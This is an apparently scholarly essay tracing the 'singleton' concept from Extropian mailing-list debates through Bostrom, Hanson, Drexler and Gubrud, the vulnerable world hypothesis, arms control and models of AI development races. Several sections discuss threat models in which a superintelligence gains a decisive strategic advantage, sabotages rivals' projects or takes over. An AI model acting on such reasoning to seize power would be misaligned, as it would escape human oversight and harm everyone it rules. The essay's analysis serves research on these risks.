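In a footnote to the 2005 paper, Bostrom describes it as a write-up of informal remarks that he published in 2002. That may well be true of the text, but the concept is at least four years older, and he first defended it among people who mostly wanted to abolish government.

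### Efficiency and coercion

The argument resumed in November with a question about software. Yudkowsky guessed that a superintelligence built for maximum efficiency would contain no duplicated calculations, and asked whether the human race needed five billion copies of the algorithm for walking. *SI: Singleton and programming* (Yudkowsky, 1998) defended the much larger claim that ideal efficiency requires "only one Post-Singularity Entity, among all the races of all the Universes".

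Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience student and one of the list's most respected members, replied that efficiency has to include robustness. If a mind keeps only one copy of each skill, he argued, damage to that copy is a disaster, and a mind spread across the solar system may need a skill that is stored as far away as Neptune. Sandberg also said that nature contains no monoliths, and asked whether anyone would design such a system from scratch. If it grew out of many older systems, it would inherit their quirks, and without separate modules it would be very hard to change.

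His last objection was that "efficient" means nothing until someone says what the system is for. When a goal is vague, or reaching it takes complex information, he thought solutions built from the bottom up tend to work better than those imposed from the top, even with much waste and duplication. This argument is close to Hayek's case against central planning, applied to the inside of a mind.

Yudkowsky answered most of these points well. He argued that five billion identical copies can all fail in the same way, so a few different algorithms for the same task might be safer. He added that a mind with enough spare computing power could rewrite its old code instead of living with it. To the appeal to nature, he replied that nature contains no web browsers either. But when Sandberg asked what the efficiency was for, Yudkowsky wrote "Ya got me". He also conceded that the group's fascination with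 better software might turn out to be as silly as the Victorians' with better steam engines.

Even if Yudkowsky was right about software, it would not follow that there should be only one entity. Several independent minds could share one library of algorithms, and a single mind could contain many duplicate algorithms. Yudkowsky also conceded part of Sandberg's case for diversity when he suggested separate algorithms for the same task. And even if ideal efficiency required a single entity, one might never form, because competing powers may stay inefficient indefinitely if none of them trusts the others enough to merge.

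Bostrom also connected the singleton with efficiency, but he meant the use of resources across all of civilisation. His example was a model of Hanson's in which rival colonists waste resources in a race through space. When asked what the efficiency was for, he replied that the hypothesis did not specify a goal. A singleton could adopt any of many goals, including letting humans and posthumans pursue their own aims without coercion.

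Peter McCluskey, another list member, said the right name for this was "noncoercive world government". He thought the words sounded odd together because Bostrom's desires were hard to satisfy all at once. On 29 November, Bostrom (1998) replied in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* that freedom from coercion does not mean getting everything one wants. He seems to have thought McCluskey meant desires in general, but McCluskey's complaint was more probably that Bostrom wanted both a world government and no coercion.

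His example did address that complaint, however. If people lived as uploads inside a computer, the singleton could arrange their world so that they were physically unable to injure or rob one another, or to stop others by force from forming voluntary communities. No police officer would need to threaten anybody, because the crimes would be impossible.

This was a clever reply to libertarians, since it gave them nearly everything they wanted from a minimal state. The inhabitants could form communities by consent, much as in Bell's Extropia, and nobody could take their property. But somebody would still have to decide what counted as property or harm before building the answer into the world, and an upload who disagreed could neither break the rule nor leave. The uploads would also have no protection from the singleton itself, which would control the computers they ran on. Bostrom had shown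 that a world authority need not coerce people day by day, but only if they could trust whoever designed it. His example also doesn't help people who still have bodies, whom a singleton would have to govern by more ordinary means. In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed a rather similar arrangement, which he called the Sysop.

### The World Transhumanist Association

During these arguments, Bostrom was also building an organisation for transhumanists who did not share the Extropians' politics. He writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 for transhumanists "across the political spectrum". Hughes gives the year as 1997, as does Bostrom in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, so perhaps the planning began then. In 1998, several dozen people in America and Europe started work on the association's two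 founding documents, a declaration and a long list of questions and answers. They published the first drafts in 1999.

The association broke with libertarianism mostly by not requiring it. The Transhumanist Declaration supported no particular party or platform and advocated the well-being of all sentient beings. It also warned that a disaster or war involving advanced technology could destroy intelligent life, and called for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". By Hughes's account, the anarcho-capitalist Extropians generally dismissed talk of catastrophe and trusted markets to deal with any real threat. The questions and answers suggested that a society worried about unequal access to enhancement could tax the rich and provide genetic enhancements through social security. They also expressed the hope that the rule of law would be extended to relations between countries.

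The Declaration does not mention a singleton, but a movement that takes extinction seriously and accepts collective decisions has removed two of the main obstacles to considering a world authority. Bell and Taillandier accordingly read Bostrom's singleton as a partial return to the idea of world government, which the Extropians had abandoned.

The two camps never separated completely. More contributed to the association's founding documents, and the Extropy Institute formally affiliated with it after some early tension. More also revised his principles, replacing "spontaneous order" with "open society", which still meant opposing authoritarian control but allowed for several kinds of liberal government. Hughes dates this revision to 2000 and presents it partly as a response to the growing number of transhumanists who were not libertarians. However, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More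 1998), which contains the revision, has a 1998 copyright date, which would mean that More made the change before the association published the first drafts of its founding documents. Most of his subscribers did not change their views with him. In a poll of the list in early 2002, 56 percent still called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15 percent chose alternatives that mostly involved a minimal state.

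## The argument from problems that only one authority could solve

Bostrom's main reason for favouring a good singleton, despite the dangers, was that some problems may have no solution as long as several independent powers remain at the top. Set out in full, this argument has four premises:

1. Some problems destroy or waste almost everything if even one top-level power refuses to cooperate.
2. Independent powers cannot reliably prevent such refusals.
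3. A single authority can prevent them.
4. The dangers of the authority are smaller than those of the problems it would solve.

Each premise could be false independently. For example, treaties alone might stop an arms race, or a world government might stop it but turn out to be worse than the race.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom lists four problems of this kind: arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, evolution toward a future that nobody would want, and extreme inequality, in which one state or group might use a great technological lead to harm or rob everyone else. The last is an odd inclusion, because that state or group might well become a singleton in the process. Bostrom answers that a singleton that already existed could have shared the benefits more fairly.

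### The race to colonise space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson worked out how a race through space might go. He announced the paper on the Extropians list in March, six months before the debate he organised there.

In his model, small ships called seeds fly between "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands grows into a colony, which uses local resources to launch more seeds. Colonies have different values and act on them independently. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it.

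Each colony chooses how long to grow before launching, and how fast and sturdy to make its seeds. In simplified form, the expected number of its seeds that reach new oases is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources that the colony has gathered by the time it launches, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. Suppose that colonies at the frontier have a G of 5. One of them could launch earlier, with fewer resources, and still have more than one successor. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This would keep happening until G fell to 1. The frontier would then be moving at the highest average speed that colonists can sustain, and each colony would have, on average, a single surviving successor. If only one seed in a million survives the journey, each colony must launch a million seeds just to keep up.

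Colonists who stop to build a pleasant civilisation lose out even without a war, because others take the next oasis before they arrive. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Much would be wasted, but not everything, because colonists in a hurry have no use for resources that take a long time to exploit.

Hanson was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, and he did not argue for a world authority. He said that other assumptions were also reasonable, and left property rights and other cooperation between colonies to later research. Bostrom went further by writing that the model predicts such a race "in the absence of a singleton", but the model assumes only that nobody enforces property rights in new oases. Independent powers might enforce those rights together, and even a singleton might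 fail to, since its police could hardly catch seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

A singleton would therefore have to act before the first ships left, probably by controlling what they carried. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes putting a superintelligent monitor aboard each probe, because a central government would struggle to rule across interstellar distances. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, would rather build federal institutions, beginning with a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency. A federation might work within the solar system, but the distances between stars would strain it as much as any other government.

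The selection pressure may also be weaker than the model implies. On the mailing list, the programmer Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that somebody would have to build a model to find out. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with settlement by very long flights, which takes only a few generations and so gives selection less time to act. In that case, colonists who care about more than speed could spread first and build their civilisation afterwards. Ten years later, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a "crucial era", a position closer to Bostrom's.

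### Evolution toward an empty future

*The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), an essay that Bostrom had left half-written since 2001, addresses the evolutionary problem. Bostrom describes two ways in which evolution could eliminate everything we care about, contrary to the common assumption that it leads to better as well as more complex forms of life. In the first, minds that run as software find it cheaper to buy specialised programs for one mental task after another, until the economy is full of intelligent activity but nobody in it is conscious. In the second, conscious software minds survive, but only those that work all the time. Humour, art and play may have spread among our ancestors because they showed off a healthy brain to potential partners and allies. If software minds can prove their quality more efficiently, these habits use up resources without bringing any benefit.

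Even a small disadvantage in growth matters over long periods. If two populations start at the same size and one grows 1 percent a year faster, it will be about 21,000 times larger after a thousand years.

A ban on violence would not prevent these scenarios, because they can happen without anyone using force. Bostrom proposes changing the "fitness function", the conditions that determine which kinds of agent multiply. An authority could, for example, tax agents that lack the valued traits and subsidise those that have them. If only some powers did this, the others would outgrow them, so he thinks that in some circumstances only global coordination would work.

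The essay makes a good case that evolution could end badly, but a weaker one that only a singleton could prevent this. Growth slows once every resource has an owner, and slower-growing people would then be safe if they could keep what they owned, though somebody would have to protect it from their much larger neighbours. A singleton used this way also partly resembles Haldane's hope of breeding people who would suit a world state. Bostrom wants to preserve what people already value, but his proposed authority would still decide which kinds of people exist in the future.

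### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Arms races are the most familiar problem on Bostrom's list. Two states would both be better off without a new weapon, but each builds it for fear that the other will. Races between AI developers can have the same structure. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) puts American spending on the nuclear arms race at 9.3 trillion dollars in 2018 money, for weapons that nobody used after 1945. The paper extends the argument from arms races to dangerous technology in general.

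Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody knows whether the urn contains one, and people cannot put a ball back after drawing it, because they cannot un-invent things.

In his main example, Bostrom supposes that when Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, Szilard had also realised that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret, and others would soon have discovered it anyway. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but some people would still have destroyed cities. Bostrom regards it as luck that a bomb actually needs several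 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, in which states cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every serious crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even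 if doing so greatly harmed them.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes": the bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Very effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing devastating harm | "Safe first strike": whoever launches nuclear weapons first survives | Global governance |
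| 2b | A great many actors gain by each doing slight harm | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated actors miss | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet | More caution, if everybody shows it |

Easy nukes would be so dangerous because there are so many people. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Threats of punishment would not deter them, and police who stopped 99 percent of them would still miss 80. Bostrom suggests that even if making people kinder halved the apocalyptic residual, this kind of risk might fall by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a new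 technology.

A singleton would be much less useful against hidden dangers. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. If they had made a similar mistake in 1945 about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, the first test might have killed everyone. A world authority could have done little about such a mistake, though it could have helped if the scientists had known of a small risk and gone ahead for fear of a German bomb.

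### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks that stopping all technological development would be a catastrophe in itself, and that changing human motives enough is nearly impossible. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones would help, but not against a lasting danger with no good protection. That leaves preventive policing within states and global governance.

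To show what very effective policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a network of computers. If AI software detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the pictures and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about 140 dollars per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He does not say when it might become that cheap. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the bill would have been nearly 1.1 trillion dollars, which is below 1 percent only after adjusting world output for price differences between countries. At market exchange rates it is about 1.2 percent. Either way the world could afford it, so money is not the main objection.

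Good policing inside a state would not stop that state from attacking another, and some governments might refuse to monitor their citizens. Bostrom therefore adds a global authority that could forbid a weapon, inspect every country, and perhaps keep a nuclear arsenal in case anybody cheated. If one release of a disease could kill billions, he argues, a country that declined to monitor its people because its constitution protects privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates. His remedy would thus require liberal countries to give up some of their constitutional protections for privacy.

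Bostrom also doubts that the world could wait until a danger became obvious. Negotiations take years, while a blogger might explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon within days. One possibility is to build the surveillance system early and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would mean preparing for "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests safeguards such as requiring several independent bodies to approve the system before it can operate.

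Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and he does not say whether the remedies would be worth their dangers. A commenter on the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* warned that journalists would mistake the Panopticon for a proposal. In 2019 several headlines said that mass surveillance might be the only way to save humanity.

The new paper keeps the central claim of *What is a Singleton?*, that independent powers may be unable to solve some coordination problems. But Bostrom now writes of a "unipolar world order", and the word "singleton" appears only in the list of references. He drops the forecast that a singleton will probably form, and leaves out the space race and evolutionary competition. AI appears as a tool for the police and as one of several possible black balls, but no longer as a possible ruler. The authority would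 need power only over the most dangerous matters, so it could leave taxes and borders alone.

In practice such an authority might be hard to distinguish from a singleton because, as with Baruch's plan, the force needed to disarm a great power could also be used for many other purposes. Bostrom even says that a single dominant superpower would be enough for this argument if it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

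The paper adds a requirement that was not on the earlier list. A world government would need some control over ordinary life as well as over every army, because private citizens with easily made nuclear weapons could still destroy its cities.

### Torres's supersingleton

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argued that the technologies that make individuals more dangerous also weaken the state's ability to enforce its laws. Torres therefore objected to other scholars' proposals that states become a little less liberal and adopt mass surveillance, because the governments doing the watching would be losing control. Torres, who later became a prominent critic of transhumanism, could see only one plausible escape, a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a "post-singularity social contract". Torres offered this as a new reason to prioritize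 the problem of controlling such a machine.

Torres therefore treats a superintelligent singleton as necessary, while Bostrom had treated it as one kind of singleton among many. Torres seems to dismiss ordinary states too quickly. Bostrom observes that states' power to monitor people is growing fast, and Torres's conclusion follows only if private weapons improve even faster. A safe superintelligence would also have to arrive before those weapons had done their damage.

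### The record of arms control

The claim that independent powers cannot reliably prevent defection is the easiest part of the argument to test, because they have tried many times. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews past attempts to ban or control technologies and finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small places or have strong reasons to want it, or when many parties are involved.

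Blinding lasers were an easy case by these standards. States agreed to ban them in 1995, before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and interest in them has stayed low. Weather modification was even easier because it never worked well enough to be militarily useful. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more impressive success because industry was already using those chemicals. The chemical weapons treaty has a fairly effective enforcement body, though a few states have used the weapons anyway. The biological weapons treaty has no such body, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme for years after signing it.

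Nuclear weapons provide evidence for both sides. Only nine states have them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Sandberg attributes their limited spread to political pressure, more than to law, and to the difficulty of obtaining the materials. But the Cold War powers accumulated about 70,000 warheads despite decades of negotiation, and scholars disagree about how likely nuclear war was. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding it, as well as researchers who think the danger was always very low.

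None of the bans in Sandberg's review was fully effective. How much this matters depends on the technology. A country that secretly produces ozone-damaging chemicals does limited harm, and other countries have time to respond. But if a single violation could kill billions, an imperfect ban would probably only delay the disaster. Sandberg expects that somebody will eventually develop cheap and deadly technologies regardless of the law.

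The record of drug bans casts doubt on the claim that a single authority could solve these problems. Governments with strong police forces and severe penalties have banned recreational drugs for decades, and people still make and take them. A world government with ordinary police would presumably do no better against a weapon that somebody could build in a kitchen. To stop such weapons, it would also need a degree of surveillance that no government has yet achieved.

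### Defence without a single authority

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann accept that much of the danger is real but look for remedies that avoid central control. They wrote the paper for the Foresight Institute, which Peterson and Drexler helped found in the 1980s to prepare for nanotechnology.

Peterson and colleagues accept that detecting secret biological or nanotechnological weapons would take very close monitoring. A government that watches everybody tends to abuse the power. If citizens watch the government in return, they can limit the abuse, but nobody has any privacy. The group suggests a decentralised network of automatic monitors that reveals nothing to people unless it detects warning signs agreed in advance. Their precedent is ThinThread, a program at the US National Security Agency that kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable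 cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system without those protections. The episode suggests that monitoring can technically protect privacy, but that an agency can easily remove the protections.

One proposed defence against nanotechnological weapons is a revival of Drexler's "active shield", a network of defensive machines that would detect and stop attacks. Engineers would design the machines in public, every country would switch them on at the same time, and the machines would monitor one another.

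Peterson and colleagues base their proposal for AI on the idea that civilisation is already a superintelligence, much as Damien Sullivan had argued in Hanson's 1998 debate. People, companies and states mostly deal with each other voluntarily, which tends to leave them better off. Peterson and colleagues want many AIs with different purposes to join this system and keep each other in check. They argue that designers who can control the first powerful AI well enough to give it the right goals should also be able to spread its abilities widely and stop it from taking over. This is a good reply to the assumption that a well-controlled AI must rule. However, while one careful developer could restrain one AI, a lasting balance would require later developers to build AIs that the others could also contain, which raises the problem of defection again.

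Peterson and colleagues admit to a similar difficulty with the shield, to which they "see no simple answer." Engineers could design the shield long before they could build it, and whichever country was ready first might attack instead of waiting for the others. Even a peaceful country might attack for fear that its rivals would.

They also write that the finished shield would "create and maintain an effective monopoly of force". A network that enforces one set of rules everywhere, and disables any part of itself that breaks them, closely resembles the self-enforcing code that Bostrom counted as a possible singleton. It would still have one important advantage over a world government, because it would have no central office for a dictator to capture. But it would have to run on secure computers. Peterson and colleagues say that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the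 1960s and 1970s, and that the world has not adopted them because too much existing software depends on insecure foundations.

A simpler alternative is to make attacks less harmful. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment might deal with an engineered pandemic without mass surveillance. This is a strong objection for diseases, since protective equipment works even when a treaty has failed. Bostrom would reply that such measures cover only some possible black balls, and that there may never be an affordable defence against a nuclear explosion.

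### Hanson's case against world government

Hanson supplied one of the original examples of a problem for a singleton to solve, but he has since warned repeatedly against world government. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), his reply to a draft of Bostrom's paper, he complained that Bostrom looked for new benefits of stronger governance without looking for new dangers. He worried about basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases, because equally extreme cases might favour weaker governance.

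Hanson also asked for evidence that individuals could do more and more damage, as many people in the technology industry believed. He had seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He quoted Sandberg, who had also found no strong trend and had calculated that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as AK-47 rifles. This is a fair answer to people who say that the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, which concerns technologies that nobody has invented yet. Such technologies could appear without any earlier trend, as easy nukes could have in 1933.

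Supporters of stronger governance sometimes reply that too little governance is worse than too much. A speaker in IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* argued in 2008 that the average person was better off under even the worst of Stalin's rule than without a government, as in Somalia. Even if true, this doesn't support a world government, because the alternative to one is the present arrangement of nearly 200 states, most of which govern their territory reasonably well and cooperate to some extent.

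In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether a world government would decay with age. Old firms grow more slowly, large software systems become so tangled that their owners eventually replace them, and empires fall. Industries with many competing firms keep innovating because new firms can replace old ones, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it. Hanson asks whether keeping the system simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay. Bostrom had partly anticipated this problem in 2005 by suggesting that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies inside itself. Variety would help these societies learn from each other, but it would do little for a decaying central authority unless they could also reform it.

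Hanson used to take some comfort from the incompetence of existing governments, which he thought could not manage a whole world for long. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that futarchy, a form of government he proposed, might remove this protection. Under futarchy, people choose measurable goals and use betting markets to select the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy whose goal was to preserve itself and please its residents might suppress every rival while its population lived comfortably but shrank toward extinction. Hanson suggests choosing a goal that could not be met if civilisation collapsed. Safety would then depend on choosing that goal correctly before the government became too strong to change.

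He also fears that a world government would forbid space colonisation. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he describes a struggle between authorities who want to prevent expansion and rebels who try to evade them. The authorities could use his 1998 model to justify a ban, since a careful government might decide to let nobody leave if free colonists would burn the cosmic commons. The monitors in Forethought's essay are one possible compromise, because colonists could go wherever they liked as long as monitors went with them.

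## The argument from a decisive technological lead

People who want a single authority have to explain why the existing powers would submit to it. One answer is that a technology could make its first owner strong enough, quickly enough, to stop everyone else from catching up and to rule without their agreement. Writers on nanotechnology were making this argument in the 1980s, and writers on AI have since adopted it with few changes.

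### Drexler's leading force

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler expected the danger to begin with the first assembler, his name for the self-copying machine central to molecular nanotechnology. Its owner could very quickly use it to build an enormous arsenal, and might also have automated engineering systems that designed a million times faster than people. Drexler called whoever was ahead the "leading force" and thought it would probably gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage". If the outcome of an arms race was in doubt, he expected the leading force to use this advantage to keep its opponents from catching up.

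He saw the Soviet Union as the likely opponent. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but cannot occupy it, so he saw some sense in giving them up and relying on resistance. Assemblers and AI would be different, because an aggressive state could use them to rule or exterminate even a nation of dedicated freedom fighters. He therefore thought the democracies had to develop them first.

Drexler considered the alternatives and rejected nearly all of them. If some scientists gave up dangerous research, others would continue it. A ban in the democracies would give the lead to a more repressive state. A worldwide treaty would have to separate permitted from forbidden work, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small, useful steps. Inspectors would also have to find microscopic machines, and software that might be in anyone's basement. Suppressing the research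 by force would mean conquering nuclear-armed countries and then trusting the conqueror never to do the research itself.

A secret crash programme was no better, because Soviet spies would notice it and their government might attack while it still could. Drexler also did not think a balance of power could last. A Cold War state could be several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but with replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He took joint development with the Soviet Union more seriously, since inspectors checking a ban would have to work almost as closely with the other side's laboratories as partners would. But even if joint development kept the two countries equal, they would be like two gunmen with drawn weapons, where the one who shoots first can remove the threat from the other.

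His own plan was for the democracies to keep their lead and use it for defence. They would build the first assemblers in sealed laboratories, keep the details secret, and perhaps destroy the records of the early designs. They would use the time this gained to develop his active shields, which were meant to protect people without threatening anyone. They would also leave other governments in control of their own territory and invite the Soviet Union to take part.

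This might not have reassured Soviet leaders, because the finished shields would have stopped them from ever building a weapon that could challenge the democracies. Drexler rejected world conquest, but if nobody could overtake the alliance or defeat the machines protecting it, it would be at least close to a singleton. He acknowledged that the world would have to cope with "a concentration of power greater than any in history", and hoped that open institutions with checks and balances could restrain it.

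The feared rival changed over time. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a 1991 book on nanotechnology, describes a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe is second and the United States is trying to catch up. In it, military strategists play nanotechnology war games and "come away shaken".

### Gubrud's race without a winner

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, agreed with Drexler about the speed of the technology but doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to rule. He thought that AI able to run factories and armies would create much the same dangers as assemblers. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, his 1997 paper, contains one of the earliest uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

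Gubrud reasoned that a technology costs far more to develop early than late, so a country that could not afford a crash programme might develop it only a few years after one that could. The leading country would have those years to decide whether to impose a world order. Nuclear weapons would still deter it for most of that time, and he doubted that elected politicians would dare to attack a large country that had not provoked them. A country with a big enough lead probably could disarm all its rivals, but he did not find such a lead plausible. But he thought that rivals would fear it, and that this fear was the best reason to expect an arms race.

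The race would be very unstable. Gubrud supposed that a replicator might copy itself in fifteen minutes. A country's disadvantage would double with each generation it lost by starting late, so a one-hour delay would leave it behind by sixteen to one. The build-up would slow only when the competitors ran short of matter and energy, possibly within hours. By then their weapons would be crowded together in the oceans and in orbit. Both sides would know that a side that struck everywhere at once would destroy much of the opposing force before a warning could reach the rest of it.

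Gubrud concluded that nations would eventually need an integrated security system, "in effect a single global regime", which they would create by agreement while keeping their own laws and customs. He wanted to begin with a ban on weapons in space, closer monitoring of national territory and nuclear disarmament. If the system could reliably stop any member from rearming, it would be a singleton or something very near one. Gubrud and Drexler both thought a balance between independent powers would fail. Gubrud expected nobody to win the race, but he ended up about as close to a singleton as Drexler, who wanted the democracies to win it.

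### From takeoff to singleton

Nobody has built an assembler of this kind, and AI gradually took its place in the argument. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the argument's usual terms. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world, and "takeoff" is the period in which machines go from roughly human ability to superintelligence.

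His reasoning starts with how long the takeoff lasts. In a fast takeoff, which lasts hours or days, the first project would probably finish before the next one had begun. In a slow takeoff, which lasts decades, several projects would advance roughly together. In between, the result depends on how far apart the projects are, and a lead of some months might be enough. The winner could use its superintelligence to invent weapons, break into its rivals' computers or otherwise stop their work. It would then have to decide whether to use its advantage to form a singleton.

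Leads in earlier races varied widely. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but the United States put a satellite into orbit only about four months after the Soviet Union. Neither lead produced a world government. In *Superintelligent takeover*, which closely follows Bostrom's chapter, Walker attributes American restraint in the 1940s to "quintessentially human considerations" that might not hold back an AI. Human leaders dislike huge gambles and need the cooperation of officials, soldiers and voters, whereas a machine with a single goal might do neither.

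The American nuclear monopoly is weaker evidence than it seems that a government would decline to use a decisive advantage. In mid-1946 the United States had only about nine atomic bombs, and the Soviet army was in central Europe. The United States may have lacked a decisive advantage as well as the will to use one, and how a government would behave if it were sure of winning remains untested.

### What a lead is worth

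The importance of speed is easy to calculate. Suppose that two projects improve along the same path, that capability doubles every T months, and that one project is L months ahead. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is then

2^(L/T)

If capability doubles every twelve months, a leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every three months, the same lead makes it 4 times as capable, and if capability doubles every month, 64 times. The same lead in time therefore gives a larger advantage when progress is faster, even if the leader works no harder.

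Whatever the ratio, the follower will reach the leader's present level in six months, so the leader has to act before then or find a way to hold the follower back. The calculation also assumes that growth continues. If both projects run into the same limit, the follower catches up. The lead could lengthen if the leader uses its better AI to speed up its research, or shrink if the follower copies or steals the results.

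A ratio of 64 also falls short of control of the world. An AI that does research 64 times as well produces designs, which somebody still has to turn into working machines. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a series of blog posts, examines what materials each imagined route to domination needs, how long it takes and how others could counter it. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons require a laboratory, but a cyberweapon requires only a computer. A cyberattack is therefore probably the quickest way to use a lead in AI. It might wreck a rival's project, but it would not by itself enable the attacker to tax or police the rival's country.

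Nuclear deterrence is the largest obstacle, because it depends on an absolute number of weapons. A country 64 times as capable as its rival still cannot safely attack if the rival can destroy ten of its cities. The stronger country would have to find or disable nearly all the rival's missiles and submarines at once, and be confident beforehand that it could. Gubrud observed that the larger nuclear powers could also expand their arsenals to tens of thousands of warheads within about a decade if they felt threatened. This expansion would help only if they saw the danger years ahead.

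Whoever holds the lead might try only to prevent anyone else from finishing a dangerous AI, which is easier than governing everyone. Some later proposals aim only at a single preventive act of this kind.

### A model of the race

Belief in a decisive lead can do harm even if the belief is false, because it gives developers a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

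In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team does not care which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

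Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, since the rival's AI would have worked with probability s. Against this, the team adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

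s = μ / (e × n)

or, if that comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Safety therefore falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile, and rises when skill matters more than corner-cutting.

Their formulas also cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everybody's. With maximum enmity and μ = 2, so that differences in skill can be up to twice as large as the gain from abandoning all precautions, the chance of disaster comes out as follows:

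| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams' knowledge of their own and each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, so if all the teams are weak, the winner will have taken few precautions. When every team's capability is public, the leader has to cut its own safety measures to stay ahead of a close runner-up, but it can take full precautions if its lead is large enough. Drexler had similarly written that the democracies needed a lead comfortable enough to proceed with caution, because they might panic if they thought they were losing.

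Extra teams can, however, reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because they make a weak team less likely to win. Public knowledge of teams' capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

Reducing enmity helps in every version. With five teams that know nobody's capability, halving e in the example above cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They add that keeping capabilities secret, another remedy, can get in the way of trust.

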